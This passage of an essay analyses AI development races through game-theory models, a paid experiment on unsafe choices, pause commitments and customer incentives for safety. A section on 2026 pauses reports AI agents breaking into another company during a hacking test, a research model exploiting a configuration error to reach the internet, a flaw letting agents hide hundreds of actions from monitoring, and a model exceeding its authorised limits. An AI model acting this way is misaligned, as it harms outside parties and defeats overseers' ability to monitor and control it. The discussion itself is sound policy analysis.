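The common rule almost stops capability research. The takeoff still ends after 69 months because compute in the model keeps doubling every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over that period. That seems very optimistic, so the version with at most a year's delay is probably a better guide to what a rule could do. The rule also maximises only the developers' combined payoff, which leaves out what customers lose by waiting and any harm to outsiders beyond the developers' own losses.

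A law could instead require more safety research and let each developer choose its own speed. If all three had to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower it to 4.1 percent. The gap arises partly because, without that rule, the developers respond to safer conditions by moving faster. They raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, which leaves none for customers. The model probably exaggerates this response because it leaves out the income real companies need from customers to pay for their chips. Even so, the safety requirement alone removes more than 21 percentage points of risk, so a legislator who couldn't get agreement on speed would still have good reason to want it.

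If one developer alone cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the common rule's. By the model's formulas, the careful developer would finish about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent. A milder cut, to 10 percent, would lower the risk to 68 percent and leave the developer roughly a one in five chance of winning. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it. The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

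Gan finds one arrangement that slows developers without a rule. If everyone published each new capability finding immediately, no one could get ahead, and they would all choose the pace that the common rule would set. This is compatible with the 2016 model, where knowing more about rivals raises the risk, because teams in that model learn only how far ahead the leader is. In Gan's model they receive the discovery itself, which removes the lead. In practice companies would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. The danger in Gan's model is losing control of AI, so someone more worried about criminals using AI to make weapons would have much less reason to want every discovery published.

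### An assumed contest

Gan inferred how much an early arrival helps a company win, rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing developers put half their compute into capability research and working out how strong the contest would have to be for them to choose that. At that share, another month of delay would lower the hazard by 8.3 percent. The cost of waiting accounts for only 0.75 of that 8.3, even when each developer acts alone, so the contest must account for the other 7.5. With three developers and a prize worth half the industry's value, this gives $\kappa = 0.075$.

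Anything else that makes companies hurry therefore counts as part of the contest. Developers might put half their compute into research because they need better models to repay investors, or because they think the danger is small. In the paper's own checks, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed share, because the developers would want to go faster than that even without a contest. A company whose managers put the risk at 5 percent would hurry even if speed didn't improve its chance of winning, so a rule that removed the contest wouldn't lead it to slow down.

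If the contest is half as strong as Gan assumes, the developers put 8 percent into research, the takeoff lasts 29 months and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it is twice as strong, they put in 95 percent and the probability is 81 percent. The result under a common rule is the same in both cases, because slowing everyone equally doesn't affect who wins. The rule is therefore much safer than the race either way, lowering the probability of catastrophe by 43 percentage points in the first case and 75 in the second.

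The starting risk matters more. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 points instead of 69. Gan's claim that the contest causes most of the difference is also weaker in this less dangerous case. In the more dangerous case, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap if it is done first, but only 39 percent if each developer already counts all the danger from its own research, for an average of 65 percent. In the less dangerous case the average is 44 percent, so most of the gap comes from developers ignoring the harm they do to each other. The model also can't reproduce the assumed race if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed.

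### Sanctions and rewards

If rivals won't restrain themselves, someone can penalise the careless ones or help the careful ones. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compare these approaches in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, using a model where teams choose between safe and unsafe work and tend to copy whichever choice does better. An unsafe team works $s$ times as fast as a safe one, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability $p$.

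Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. Two unsafe teams then collect prizes half again as often as two safe ones and keep them with probability $1-p$, so they do better on average if $1.5(1-p)$ is above one. This gives three ranges:

| Probability that an unsafe winner loses everything | Best for the teams as a group | What teams end up doing without incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
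| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

In the middle range, all the teams would be better off if they all worked safely, but an unsafe team can beat a safe one to the whole prize, so unsafe work spreads. Sanctions help. A safe team can report an unsafe rival to the authorities or refuse to share knowledge with it, which slows the rival but also slows the safe team somewhat. If the sanction is strong enough to stop the rival completely, safe teams gain the advantage throughout the middle range, even when they slow themselves just as much.

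The same sanctions do harm when the risk is in the lowest range. If they take little from the team imposing them and hurt the target a lot, safe teams drive out unsafe ones, although the faster work would have been better for everyone in the model. Rewards, such as sharing staff or knowledge with other safe teams, don't cause this problem. Where the risk is higher, though, rewards are usually weaker than sanctions. They work better only when the giver loses a lot and the receiver gains much more than the giver loses. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that sanctions may suit technologies with a known high risk, such as new aircraft.

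This is a good argument for making penalties rise with risk, but the 33 percent threshold holds only if the team that took the risk bears the whole loss. If each disaster also costs outsiders as much as the prize is worth, unsafe work is best for society only when $1.5(1-2p)$ is above one, and the threshold falls to 17 percent. For a frontier model whose failure could cost outsiders many times the developer's profit, there may be almost no level of risk at which carelessness is worth encouraging.

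### Paid volunteers in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant managed a technology company and competed against one other person. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that had gone further won a bonus worth £2, but a winner could lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of this loss rose with how often the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

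After the first round, participants made the unsafe choice 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found almost no difference (a standardised effect of 0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). The effect between 10 and 60 percent was larger, at 0.34, but the researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results. Participants' willingness to take risks, which was tested separately, didn't predict their choices.

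The other player's behaviour mattered more. In a model that also accounted for the players' positions and their own last moves, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This was an exploratory finding, and each choice depended on everything that had happened before, so it doesn't prove that one player's unsafe choice caused the other's. But it fits the idea that people find it hard to stay careful while a rival rushes ahead.

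The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. In one version of the analysis, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had chosen safely in the previous round. That result was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment also had no condition without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition.

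The flat response between 60 and 90 percent is the more interesting result for anyone designing penalties. In the riskiest version, a player who always chose the unsafe option and won would lose everything nine times out of ten, yet most choices were still unsafe. A company with lawyers, directors and billions of dollars at stake may well respond more strongly than a volunteer playing for £2. But it would be unwise to assume that developers in a race will become proportionally more careful as penalties get heavier.

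### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new condition fits the 2016 model, in which the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. It also makes the commitment weakest when several developers are level and the race is most dangerous.

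Both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training by the end of August, although the newsletter Transformer called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller experiments continued. It also began to monitor its most capable models more closely. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's estimate that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the models themselves. At that rate, a developer that spent $1 billion on running the models would pay another $200 million to monitor them. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments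 for several weeks, and it had already held back its Mythos models from general release for months.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training of its most capable models resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models now practise on stored copies of web pages, because OpenAI considers a live connection too risky for now. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI safety, and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times'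 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations hadn't verified this by late October.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

So developers do sometimes hold back training or products for safety while their rivals carry on. But the training pauses were short. Even in Gan's model, an 11-day delay would lower a developer's chance of winning the prize only from 33.3 to 32.7 percent, whereas a full year's delay would roughly halve it if the rivals didn't respond. Anthropic and OpenAI also held back some training in the same summer, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by pausing alone. Delaying or shelving a product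 can cost a company much more in sales, though it can continue its research in the meantime.

OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its agents had attacked another company, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. A developer that can't control its agents faces angry customers, investigations and possibly lawsuits. These pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer will accept losses after a visible failure traced to it. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for months because of a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone, and Anthropic's change of policy suggests that even a cautious company doesn't want to promise that.

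### Customers who pay for safety

A developer can also earn back some of what it spends on safety. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts needs to know that the agent won't send money to the wrong place or enter systems it isn't authorized to use. If a developer spends $500 million a year on making its agents more reliable and keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it recovers the cost once that work brings in $1 billion a year in new sales. Rivals then have a reason to copy the safety work instead of undercutting the developer on price. Buyers in Tsoy's model reward a safer supplier in this way.

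Gan's race leaves this out, because the developers in it earn nothing from customers along the way. Adding such income would probably slow them down somewhat, at least if customers could tell a safe model from an unsafe one, which is often difficult. A buyer can see within weeks that an agent makes fewer mistakes with invoices, but it can't see whether the developer has lowered the chance of a disaster from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. Independent tests would help careful developers charge for work that customers can't check themselves.

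However, customers mostly pay for their own safety. Keeping agents inside the systems they are supposed to use protects both the buyer and everyone else, so customers may pay well for it. But refusing to help with biological weapons protects strangers. A drug company gains almost nothing when the model refuses a terrorist, and loses something each time it refuses one of the company's own biologists. Amodei complains that competitors advertise their models as more permissive than Anthropic's, which suggests that some customers already prefer to buy elsewhere.
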